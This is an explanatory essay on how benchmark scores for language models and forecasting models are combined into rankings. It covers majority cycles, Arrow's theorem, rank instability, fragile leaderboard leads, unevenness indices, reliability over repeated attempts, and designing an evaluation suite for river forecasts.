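On MMLU's Formal Logic questions, GPT-4 had an accuracy of 0.65 and took 0.49 seconds per answer. An average of those two numbers depends on the unit of time. If time is measured in milliseconds, 0.49 becomes 490 and accuracy hardly affects the average. Rescaling both metrics to run from 0 to 100, as in the river example, requires a baseline and a perfect result, and neither is obvious for time.

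Ranks don't depend on units. The fastest model comes first whether the organisers measure time in seconds or milliseconds, and ranks for time and accuracy are on the same scale. For this reason, Liang and colleagues, who call averaging different metrics "dubious semantically", chose a rank-based rule for HELM Lite, a smaller version of HELM.

### A majority cycle on Formal Logic

The simplest way to combine ranks is to treat each metric as a voter and compare the models two at a time. Whichever model more metrics prefer wins the comparison. Gordienko and colleagues give these results for three models on Formal Logic:

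| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, because it is more accurate and gives shorter answers. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model beats one of the others and loses to the other, so no ranking agrees with all three results. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described for elections in 1785.

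The length comparisons show how much information is lost when scores are turned into ranks. A one-letter answer takes one byte, so Qwen1.5's average of 2.00 bytes probably means it put a space or a line break next to every letter. That extra character counts as much in the ranking as the 16-percentage-point gap in accuracy between GPT-4 and Qwen1.5.

Gordienko and colleagues found majority cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle under any three of six metrics, which allows roughly 30,000 combinations per subject, so the figure doesn't mean that majority voting usually fails. They also tested 83 smaller sets of three to nine models in each subject, using only accuracy, time and length as metrics. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 3,825 of these 4,731 cases, or 81%. But a leaderboard ranks all its models at once, so a single cycle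 anywhere prevents a complete ranking by majority, and larger sets of models contain more possible cycles.

### Average rank, Borda count and mean win rate

Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, because every model gets one number and numbers always have an order. Three common rules come to the same thing. Suppose $m$ models compete and a model ranks $r$-th on a metric. It then beats $m - r$ of the other $m - 1$ models. The Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century, gives it $m - r$ points. The mean win rate, which HELM Lite uses, is the share of other models that it beats, averaged over tasks or metrics. If $\bar{r}$ is the model's average rank and there are no ties,

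$$\text{mean win rate} = \frac{m - \bar{r}}{m - 1}$$

so all three rules put the models in the same order.

They also share the flaw that adding one model can change the order of the others, as Gordienko and colleagues demonstrate on High School World History. They took the 15 most accurate models with complete data and averaged their ranks on accuracy, time and length. Claude-3-Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude-3-Opus dropped to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

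Llama-2 came last on accuracy, so it didn't change any other model's rank on that metric. On time it was slower than GPT-3.5 but faster than Claude-3-Opus, so Claude-3-Opus dropped one place and GPT-3.5 stayed where it was. A new model can lower another by at most one place per metric, so the sums of ranks for these two models must have been very close beforehand. Close totals seem to be common, since adding a model reversed at least one pair among the top 15 in 44 of the 57 subjects. But 15 models form 105 pairs, and many of those reversals may have been far from the top.

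In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) give a smaller example with nine tasks. The models rank as follows on each task:

| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order after Model 4 enters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

With three models, each has 18 comparisons. Models 1 and 2 win 10 of them each, and Model 3 wins 7. After Model 4 enters, Model 2 has won 19 of 27 and Model 1 has won 16, so Model 2 now leads alone. (The paper credits Model 1 with 17 wins, which is a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

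Model 4 comes directly behind Model 2 on all nine tasks, as a slightly weaker copy of Model 2 would. The developer of Model 2 could therefore break the tie for first place by entering such a copy, and each further copy would widen the lead by three wins. This wouldn't work under majority voting, but majority voting can't rank these models because the results form a cycle. Model 1 beats Model 2 on six tasks to three, Model 2 beats Model 3 on seven to two, and Model 3 beats Model 1 on five to four.

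Rofin and colleagues measured how often this kind of instability occurs on real leaderboards. They started with two random models, added the rest one at a time, and counted how often a new model changed the order of those already ranked. Under the Borda count, this happened on average about 8 times on GLUE, which has 30 models, and 5 times on SuperGLUE, which has 22. Under Copeland's rule, which ranks models by their majority wins minus their majority losses, it happened about 3 times on GLUE and about once on SuperGLUE. It never happened with the mean score, because adding a model doesn't change the scores of the others.

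Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's mean win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison. The Virtual Cell Challenge's Generalist Prize, which went to the entry with the best average rank on seven metrics, has the same weakness. Its winner could in principle have depended on which 50 entries made the shortlist.

### Arrow's theorem

Would a cleverer rule avoid both cycles and reversals? The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that none can, if it uses only rankings and has to satisfy a few other modest conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) presents the result as an answer to a general question about choosing together, whether the options are policies, candidates or distributions of income. In a benchmark, the options are models and the voters are metrics or tasks. With at least three models and at least two metrics, no rule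 can meet all five of these conditions:

| Condition | Meaning for a benchmark | A rule that breaks only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works whatever rankings the metrics produce | Majority voting, used only where it gives no cycle |
| Social ordering | The result is a complete ranking without cycles | Majority voting |
| Weak Pareto | If every metric puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking | Alphabetical order |
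| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two models depends only on how each metric orders those two | Average rank |
| Non-dictatorship | No single metric always decides | Accuracy alone |

The conflict has a short explanation in the special case where a rule combines three metrics and treats all metrics alike and all models alike. Independence then requires the rule to settle every two-to-one split the same way, by always choosing the majority's preference, always choosing the minority's, or always declaring a tie. On Formal Logic, all three pairs of models split two to one, so siding with the majority produces the cycle described above, and siding with the minority produces the same cycle in reverse.

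The remaining possibility is that a two-to-one split produces a tie. Suppose three metrics rank models X, Y and Z in the orders X-Y-Z, X-Z-Y and Y-X-Z. The metrics split two to one on X and Y, and again on Y and Z, so both pairs tie. A consistent ranking must then tie X and Z as well, but this violates weak Pareto because all three metrics put X above Z. Arrow's theorem is much more general because it doesn't assume that the metrics are treated equally. Even a rule that gives accuracy more votes than length fails, unless one metric always decides.

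The theorem proves that every such rule must sometimes go wrong. To find out how often, we need measurements on real benchmarks.

### More disagreement between tasks, less stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt measured two properties of 18 benchmarks. The first is diversity, which is how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models. They add up each model's ranks over all $n$ tasks to get a total $R_i$. If all tasks agree, these totals are as far apart as they can be, and if the tasks have nothing in common, the totals are nearly equal. With $m$ models and an average total of $\bar{R}$, the diversity is

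$$W = 1 - \frac{12 \sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{n^2 (m^3 - m)}$$

which is 0 if all tasks agree and close to 1 if the ranks look random. In the nine-task example, the three models' totals are 17, 17 and 20, so the diversity is 0.96.

The other property is sensitivity, which measures how far an irrelevant change can disturb the overall ranking. For each of the 11 benchmarks that rank by win rate, Zhang and Hardt first ranked only the top 20% of models. They then searched the remaining 80% for the group of models whose addition would change that order most. In more than half of these benchmarks, at least one top model moved at least half the greatest possible distance.

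Adding a model to a benchmark that ranks by mean score doesn't change the order of the others, so Zhang and Hardt tested the remaining seven benchmarks differently. They calculated what would happen if the organisers replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shouldn't change which models do better on the task, but it shrinks the gaps between them, so the task counts for less in the average. They were therefore measuring how sensitive each ranking is to the weights of its tasks. The following results are for three of the seven, including Open LLM, a public leaderboard of language models.

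| Benchmark | Diversity | Share of pairs reversed | Largest move of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

(The last column is a percentage of the greatest possible move.)

For the score-based benchmarks, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs reversed and at 0.77 with the largest move. For the rank-based ones, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. Zhang and Hardt conclude that a benchmark becomes more diverse only by becoming less stable.

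This has to be true at the extremes. If every task ranks the models identically, neither reweighting the tasks nor adding a model can change the order. If the tasks disagree strongly, the models' totals are close together and a small change can reverse their order, as with the two river models that both averaged 60. Zhang and Hardt's plots also include artificial benchmarks from both extremes, one with a single task copied 100 times and one with random scores, and these help produce a clear upward line.

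The sizes are harder to interpret, because sensitivity describes the worst case that a search can find. For the table above, the search could leave only 1% of a task's answers intact, and sometimes less, which cuts the task's weight by a factor of 100. Few organisers would call that change trivial. But even when the search had to leave at least half of the answers intact, 13% of the pairs on Open LLM changed order, and one model moved by 45% of the greatest possible distance.

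Stability isn't a good aim by itself, since the copied task is perfectly stable but adds no information beyond the original. A suite that tests noisy data, scarce data and extrapolation is supposed to contain tasks that rank models differently, so its overall ranking will tend to be fragile. The Lorenz results fit this, since the LSTM and the reservoir computer swapped places when the scores were rescaled.

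### When majority voting works

Gordienko and colleagues answer this pessimism by questioning the first of Arrow's conditions, that a method must handle every possible set of rankings. A benchmark only has to handle the sets its metrics produce, and these often have some structure. The researchers examine three kinds of structure that rule out majority cycles.

Rankings are single-peaked if we can arrange the models along a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. The line might run from small models to large ones, with speed highest at the small end and accuracy highest at the large end. The results for three models on the subject Human Aging give single-peaked rankings.

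| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 85.7% | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4% | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2% | 0.380 | 1.013 |

Each metric ranks a different model first, but the rankings are single-peaked along the table's order. Accuracy ranks the models from top to bottom, time ranks them from bottom to top, and length ranks the middle model first. With three models, rankings are single-peaked exactly when at least one model never comes last, as is true of GPT-4-0613 here. On Formal Logic, each model comes last once, so the rankings are not single-peaked.

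Single-peaked rankings can't produce a majority cycle when the number of metrics is odd. If the metrics are ordered by the position of their top models, the middle metric and those after it form a majority. They all rank the middle metric's top model above any model further left. By the same argument, a majority ranks it above any model further right. It therefore beats every other model, and repeating the argument without it gives second place, and so on.

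Group-separable rankings also prevent cycles if the number of metrics is odd. In such rankings, any set of models can be split into two groups so that each metric puts one whole group above the other, though metrics may disagree about which group that is. A set of large, accurate models and small, fast ones might split this way. The last kind of structure is near-agreement, where any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

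Gordienko and colleagues measured how common these structures are by combining 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics. The metrics were four variants of accuracy, which differ only in how strictly they match the answer's format, plus time and length. Of the resulting 3,486 settings, 1,426 (41%) had single-peaked rankings in all 57 subjects, 1,208 (35%) had group-separable ones and 461 (13%) had near-agreement.

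These figures understate the problem when the metrics measure different things. Rankings were single-peaked throughout in 411 of the 415 settings that used only variants of accuracy, but in only 33% of those that included time or length. The number of models also matters. With three metrics, the rankings in a single subject were single-peaked 93% of the time for three models but only 23% for nine. Even 23% is far more than chance, since random rankings of nine models would almost never be single-peaked.

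The figure of 1,426 also depends on how ties are broken. Gordienko and colleagues put tied models in alphabetical order, which makes metrics with ties agree more than the data justify. When they broke ties at random, the share of settings that were single-peaked in every subject fell from 41% to 30%.

Majority voting often works even without any of these structures. On OpenML, a collection of data sets on which the researchers compared seven classification methods by accuracy and two computing times, only 4 of 80 data sets had one of the structures. Yet majority voting gave a complete ranking on 40 of the 80, and on another 21 one method beat all the others. When no method does, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it. On 18 of the remaining 19 data sets, this group had fewer than seven methods. Reporting the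 group seems better than forcing an order on models that beat each other in a cycle.

Majority voting can produce a bad ranking even when there are no cycles. On Human Aging, it puts GPT-4-0613 first, GPT-3.5 second and GPT-4-1106 last, although GPT-4-1106 answered 191 of the 223 questions correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 170. GPT-3.5 ranks higher because it was 0.09 seconds faster per answer and used three fewer bytes over the whole test. Two of the three metrics measure efficiency, so a model that is slightly better on both can rank above a more accurate one. The choice of metrics implicitly sets how much each quality counts, as the choice of tasks does for an average.

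Small measurement differences can also decide the order. When Gordienko and colleagues allowed each model's time to vary by up to 10%, only 67% of the complete rankings produced by majority voting were certain to stay the same. First place on this exam can also be fragile when accuracy alone decides it, as the leaderboards in the next section show.

### Using the sizes of the differences

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use order alone. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer Kassem, 2026) discusses the same problem for scientists who choose between theories by several criteria. A ranking doesn't show whether a theory came first on a criterion by a wide or a narrow margin. Rules that also use the size of the margins can escape the theorem.

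The Formal Logic cycle disappears once someone decides how much accuracy they would trade for a faster answer. Suppose, ignoring length, that a user would give up a fixed amount of accuracy to save a tenth of a second per answer.

| Accuracy worth giving up to save 0.1 seconds | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Less than about 9 points | GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 |
| About 9 to 31 points | Qwen1.5, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 |
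| More than about 31 points | Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |

The limits come from the table of results. GPT-4 is 16 points more accurate than Qwen1.5 and 0.17 seconds slower, a gain of 9.4 points per tenth of a second. It is 25 points more accurate than GPT-3.5 and 0.08 seconds slower, a gain of 31 points per tenth of a second. However many points a tenth of a second is worth, the ranking has no cycle, and adding a fourth model can't reverse the order of any pair. Hardly anyone would give up nine points of accuracy to save a tenth of a second, so most users would rank GPT-4 first, a result that three equal votes couldn't produce.

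Weights that put the metrics on a common scale are hard to justify. Zhang and Hardt object that any common scale for different tasks is arbitrary, and that a point may be much easier to gain on one task than on another. Rofin and colleagues call comparability a demanding assumption when the criteria are as different as performance and computing cost. Weights that suit a live chat service would be wrong for someone who runs a batch of questions overnight. But giving each metric an equal vote also implies weights, and these change with every pair of models. On Formal Logic, for example, GPT-3.5's advantages of 0.08 seconds and 0.17 bytes outweigh GPT-4's 25-point lead in accuracy. If the weights are explicit, readers can at least see them and substitute their own.

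The scale must also stay fixed when new models arrive. If the organisers give 0 to the slowest model and 100 to the fastest, adding a very slow model moves the other models' scores close together near 100. Differences in time between those models then affect the ranking less, and two models that haven't changed can swap places again. Fixed limits or a fixed baseline prevent this.

Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) reports a mean score for each model instead of a win rate. The best model with downloadable weights, Qwen3 235B, scored 0.786, and that figure doesn't depend on which other models were tested.

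## Language-model leaderboards: uneven results under a high average

A mean score on a fixed scale avoids the ranking paradoxes of HELM MMLU, but it doesn't show which tasks produce a model's lead. A model can have the same lead in the mean whether it is slightly ahead on almost every task or behind on most tasks and far ahead on a few.

In *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Oh (2026) examined ten public leaderboards to see how often a higher mean reflects a broad lead. Oh compared every pair among the 20 models with the best means on each leaderboard (14 for time series) and applied three checks to the winner of each pair.

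### Three checks on a first place

The last column of this table shows the checks applied to the LSTM and the reservoir computer, which averaged 64.54 and 54.87 on the Lorenz system.

| Check | Calculation | Passes if | LSTM against reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | Average difference between the two models' scores, divided by the standard deviation of the differences across tasks | Above 0.2 | 9.7 / 40 = 0.24 |
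| Share of tasks won | Tasks on which the winner scores higher (a tie isn't a win) | Above 60% | 6 of 12, or 50% |
| Breakdown point | Smallest share of tasks whose removal reverses the order | Above 20% | 2 of 12, or 17% |

Oh finds the breakdown point by removing the winner's best tasks one at a time. Without E4, the long forecast from medium noise, the LSTM still leads by 32 points summed across the remaining eleven scores. Removing E10 as well puts the reservoir ahead. The LSTM's first place therefore passes the check on effect size but fails the other two.

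Oh calls a comparison fragile if the winner fails at least one check. The last column below gives the share of pairs that differ significantly under the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard way to estimate whether chance alone could produce such one-sided differences.

| Leaderboard | What the models do | Tasks | Fragile pairs | Significant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Answer exam questions | 57 | 39% | 75% |
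| Open VLM | Answer questions about images | 29 | 42% | 64% |
| LiveBench | Answer regularly replaced questions | 21 | 44% | 49% |
| Open ASR | Transcribe speech | 8 | 46% | 9% |
| VBench | Generate video | 16 | 54% | 36% |
| TabArena, regression | Predict numbers from tables | 13 | 58% | 38% |
| TabArena, multiclass | Choose among several classes | 8 | 59% | 7% |
| TabArena, binary | Choose between two classes | 30 | 61% | 44% |
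| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | Forecast time series | 72 | 62% | 58% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | Forecast time series | 72 | 75% | 65% |

Over all 1,702 pairs, 52% are fragile, which supports Oh's headline claim of "more than half". But on both leaderboards for text-only language models, HELM MMLU and LiveBench, most pairs pass all three checks. The two TSFM-Bench rows cover the same models and data, but the fragile share rises from 62% to 75% when the errors are squared, because a single badly forecast data set can then dominate the mean.

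### Whether the thresholds are too strict

Oh describes the thresholds as lenient and says the checks catch distinct kinds of failure. The second claim looks too strong. If the differences between two models follow a bell curve across tasks, all three results depend only on the effect size. The winner wins more than 60% of the tasks when the effect size is above 0.25, and its breakdown point is above 20% when the effect size is above 0.35. So any pair that passes the removal check would also pass the other two.

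On HELM MMLU, the three checks mostly flag the same pairs. The effect-size check fails 23% of pairs, the tasks-won check 34% and the removal check 35%, but only 39% fail at least one. If the checks were independent, 67% would fail at least one.

The removal check is harsher when there are many tasks. On HELM MMLU, a model has to stay ahead without the 11 subjects that favour it most, but on a leaderboard with eight tasks, it has to stay ahead without only one. The thresholds are therefore fairly strict with 57 tasks and far too lenient with eight, which is why the Wilcoxon results differ so much from the fragility rates. On HELM MMLU, 75% of pairs differ significantly but only 61% pass all three checks. On Open ASR, 54% pass the checks although only 9% differ significantly.

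When Oh required the winner to take more than half of the tasks instead of 60%, the fragile share on HELM MMLU fell only from 39% to 35%. In 15% of pairs, the model with the higher mean failed this looser test, scoring higher on half of the subjects or fewer. Oh also writes that the rates on all ten leaderboards stay above 50% under looser thresholds, which can't be right, since four start below 50%.

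The fragile share on HELM MMLU is 53% among the top ten models, 39% among the top 20 and 20% among the top 60. The higher share near the top is expected because those models' scores are so close together, with the first two only 0.07 percentage points apart. But these are the models people compare when they look for the best one.

Oh concludes that adding tasks doesn't reduce the fragile share. When Oh recalculated the results with random subsets of the 57 subjects, the share was 30% with seven subjects, compared with 39% with all 57.

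The conclusion is right, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it seems. A model that wins 55% of 57 subjects would probably win about 55% of 570 similar ones. Adding tasks makes that figure more certain but not larger, and the same is true of the effect size and the breakdown point. Small samples also exaggerate the winner's lead. If two models are equally good, whichever happens to be ahead passes the effect-size check about 60% of the time with seven tasks and about 14% of the time with 57. The rise from 30% to 39% may just be this exaggeration shrinking as tasks are added.

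Oh advises making weaker claims when a lead is fragile. Readers can't tell from the checks whether two models are equally good everywhere or each is much better in some areas, which is more useful to know when choosing a model.

### HARMONY: one number for unevenness

*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) looks at one model at a time. Its index, HARMONY, is meant to show whether a model's overall accuracy on a benchmark fairly summarizes its accuracy on each kind of question in it.

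The method first sorts the questions into 2 to 20 clusters, counting two questions as similar if the model's predicted probabilities for the words of the answer are similar on both. Each model therefore gets its own division of the benchmark. On a test set built from four known subjects, and on a set of high-school subjects from MMLU, the index calculated from these clusters closely followed the index calculated from the true subjects.

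Let $w_i$ be the share of questions in cluster $i$, $a_i$ the model's accuracy there, and $\mu$ its overall accuracy. Each of the $k$ clusters gets a share

$$p_i = \frac{w_i\, e^{-((a_i-\mu)/b)^2}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-((a_j-\mu)/b)^2}}$$

which shrinks quickly as the cluster's accuracy moves away from the overall figure. HARMONY is the entropy of these shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

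$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

It is 1 if all clusters have equal shares and 0 if one cluster has everything. The constant $b$ sets what distance from the mean counts as far. Uzunoğlu and colleagues set it to 1.48 times the median distance of the cluster accuracies from their median, with a minimum of 0.02, or two percentage points.

Across 36 models and 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, the HARMONY index tended to vary more between models on benchmarks where its average was lower, with a correlation of −0.79 between the average and the variance. On these benchmarks, whether the headline accuracy is a fair summary depends more on the model.

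They then rebalanced the benchmarks by deleting questions that closely resembled others. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, stayed about the same. On PubMedQA, which asks about medical research abstracts, it shifted substantially, often by a statistically significant amount. So part of a model's score on PubMedQA depends on how many questions of each kind its makers happened to include. The contrast between the benchmarks is partly built in, however, because Uzunoğlu and colleagues deleted more questions where HARMONY was low. (They examine the deletion rate separately in an appendix.)

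Does a high HARMONY rule out a failed regime? Four invented profiles, each with ten clusters of equal size, suggest that it doesn't.

| Accuracy in the ten clusters | Mean | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|
| 90% in all ten | 90% | 1.00 |
| 90% in nine, 10% in one | 82% | 0.95 |
| 90% in five, 10% in five | 50% | 1.00 |
| 90% in six, 85% in two, 95% in two | 90% | 0.78 |

In the second profile, most clusters have identical accuracies, so $b$ is 0.02. The nine good clusters are each 8 points from the mean and get equal shares, while the failed cluster is 72 points away and gets almost nothing. With nine equal shares out of a possible ten, the index is $\ln 9 / \ln 10$, or 0.95. It would be the same if the model had scored 70% on the failed cluster instead of 10%.

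The third model fails half of the benchmark, and none of its cluster scores is within 40 points of its mean. But every cluster is equally far from that mean, so the shares are equal and HARMONY is perfect. The fourth model gets the lowest HARMONY value, although it has no weakness that most users would notice.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues say that the index describes how performance is distributed, not how large the differences are, and they recommend it as a diagnostic alongside accuracy. Real clusters are also rarely as tidy as those in these profiles. But they also say that a high value means the overall accuracy reflects the clusters well, which isn't true of the second and third profiles. Like an average, an index of unevenness is an aggregate and can hide a failed regime.

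### Humanity's First Exam

Accuracy is often an average over repeated attempts as well as over questions. Suppose one model answers 97 of 100 questions correctly every time and never solves the other three. A second model can answer all 100 but has a 3% chance of getting a question wrong on any attempt. Both average 97%. If a question counts only when four attempts in a row are right, the first model still scores 97% and the second drops to about 89%.

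*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this difference. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations. The variations change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

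The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they could solve every family. But when a family counted only if a model answered all four variants correctly on every repeated try, the five averaged 85.8%. The best of them, which Faisal identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, so it gave at least one wrong answer in about ten families.

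Weaker models fell much further, to as low as 18.6% among the twelve models that Kelly and colleagues plot. They were unreliable on most tasks even though they were capable of nearly all of them. All twelve models solved at least 98.5% of the families when allowed repeated tries.

The top five models' errors are concentrated in a minority of question families. To pass a family, a model must answer each of its four questions correctly on all four tries, or 16 correct answers in all. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would pass only 61% of families, far below the 85.8% that these models averaged.

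Many of those hard families seem to involve images. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Rojas (2026) breaks this down in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, with 31% of wrong answers misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% miscounting objects. Images appear in 316 of the 544 questions, so even if they made no difference, about 58% of the errors would fall on those questions. The excess is smaller than "73%" suggests, but a question with an image still went wrong about twice as often as one without. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

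Kelly and colleagues searched for easy questions on which a failure would look absurd. Each family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries in May or June 2026, so the 85.8% doesn't apply to easy questions in general. Someone who asks a model ordinary easy questions will see fewer failures, but how many fewer is unknown because the exam contains no random sample of easy questions.

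Another image test supports the same conclusion without that selection. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) asks each model 161 questions about scientific images three times and scores it on the share it answers correctly in all three runs. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, or 103 questions. Artificial Analysis found that models solve similar numbers of questions at least once, but that the top scorers are far more consistent. A leaderboard that counted one success in three tries would have shown much smaller gaps between the models.

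### The evidence that one scale is enough

A single number predicts a great deal, despite what it leaves out. For language models, there is good evidence that one shared ability accounts for most of the differences in their scores.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model one number for capability and each benchmark two, one for difficulty and one for slope. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

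$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

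Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. It explained an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The scale can also compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, which is useful because most benchmarks become too easy for new models within a few years.

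The capability number also correlates with the time horizon, which was not used in the fit. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. Combining many tests seems to average out their quirks and capture something more general than most of them measure alone. Someone who doesn't yet know what they will use a model for therefore has good reason to look at the overall number first.

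A newer study of agents found much the same. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model with two harnesses, the software through which a model uses tools and files. One shared factor explained most of the variation in scores. They picked 12 benchmarks, and each of the other 42 ranked the models much like one of those 12, with a rank correlation of at least 0.7. Three tasks per benchmark were enough to reproduce its ranking closely, with an average correlation of 0.92.

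Both studies also found exceptions. Ho and colleagues say that capability isn't really one number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. In Shi and colleagues' results, FinanceAgent and LabBench, two benchmarks of specialised skills, were hard to predict from the rest. Other hard benchmarks were easy to predict, so difficulty wasn't the reason.

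### What a correlation across models leaves open

Predictions that explain 81% of the variation in scores can still have large errors. The typical error is 44% of the standard deviation of the scores (the square root of the unexplained 19%). If the models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, the prediction is typically off by about 9. These predictions come from a fit that already included the scores being predicted.

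A correlation also reflects only the differences between models, not how high they score. Suppose every model scores exactly 60 points lower on extrapolation than on clean data. The correlation is then a perfect 1, and the clean-data scores would show which model extrapolates best, though none may extrapolate well enough to use. Ho and colleagues' formula can represent such a shared weakness as a high difficulty, but only after the models have been tested on extrapolation.

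One model's failure barely affects the correlation between tasks either. Suppose 100 models each score the same on two tasks, with a standard deviation of 20 points across models. If one average model's score on the second task then drops by 60 points, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.96. A researcher would reasonably report that the two tasks measure the same thing, but that report would badly mislead someone using that model for the second task.

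The range of models matters as well. Ho and colleagues' scale runs from Claude 2 and earlier models to GPT-5, and Shi and colleagues tested models from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. Over such a range, the stronger models are better at nearly everything, and this alone produces high correlations. Suppose general ability varies between models with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each model also has its own strengths and weaknesses on each task, with a standard deviation of 8. The correlation between two tasks is then

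$$\frac{20^2}{20^2+8^2} = 0.86$$

Among the ten best models, general ability might vary by only 2 points while each model's individual strengths and weaknesses stay as large as before, so the correlation drops to 0.06.

This would explain how one factor can account for most benchmark scores while more than half of the comparisons among HELM MMLU's top ten are fragile. A single scale separates a frontier model from a small or old one very well, but it is a poor guide to which of two frontier models is better at reading a chart or extrapolating from scarce data.

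## How to design a suite of scores

Many of the problems in the cases so far began before anyone ran a model, when the organisers chose the tasks, the zero point or how to treat failures. These choices are easier to get right when made in a fixed order, because each depends on the ones before it.

To illustrate the order, suppose a river authority wants a model that forecasts tomorrow's water level at its gauging stations, so that it can warn towns of floods. It has three candidates, Models G, H and J.

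### The decision

The authority starts by writing down what it will use the scores for, which is to choose one model to run at all its stations. Each evening, a duty officer will use that model's forecast to decide whether to warn a town. The authority can therefore leave out many possible scores. Accuracy in a dry summer hardly matters, and neither does computing time if the model runs once a day. Someone planning a reservoir would need different scores for the same rivers.

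### Conditions of use, separately and together

The authority then lists the conditions in which the model will have to work. These differ in gauge quality (some gauges stick or drift), length of record (30 years at some stations, two at others), and whether a flood stays within the recorded range or rises above it.

The last condition is easy to leave out, because nobody has data on floods that haven't happened yet. *HydroTuring* (2026), a set of physical checks for river models, gives a good reason to include it. It tested the published version of a flood-forecasting LSTM on the 11 of its 37 checks that suited the model, using partly artificial inputs. The model failed every check that moved its inputs outside the range of the training data. In one, no rain fell for two years, yet the predicted flow never receded.

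The authority can imitate an unprecedented flood by removing the largest floods from the training data and testing the model on them, as Sun and colleagues did with cyclones. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) describes such an experiment on rivers. The researchers trained the models without any year that had a flow above the level expected once in five years, and the models underestimated the largest flows.

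Two kinds of gauge, two lengths of record and two kinds of flood make eight combinations, or regimes. The authority could run only four tests by starting from the easiest regime and changing one condition at a time, but it would miss Model G's failure when all three difficulties occur together. On a scale where 0 is a trivial forecast and 100 is about as good as a forecast can be, Model G scores 92 in the easiest regime, 86 with a faulty gauge, 84 with a short record and 80 on floods above the range. With all three difficulties at once, it scores −40, far below the 66 it would score if the separate losses of 6, 8 and 12 points added up.

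Crossing two conditions, such as record length and gauge faults, is useful when their effects may interact. A model can learn what a sticking gauge looks like from 30 years of data, but with only two years it may fit the fault as if it were the river's behaviour.

When conditions are crossed, each additional yes-or-no condition doubles the number of regimes. The authority could leave out the time of day, for example, if it has no reason to think gauges fail differently at night. Some combinations also make no sense. Halady, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?*, crossed 12 image tasks with 14 data sets and tested 106 of the 168 possible pairs.

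### A metric for each regime

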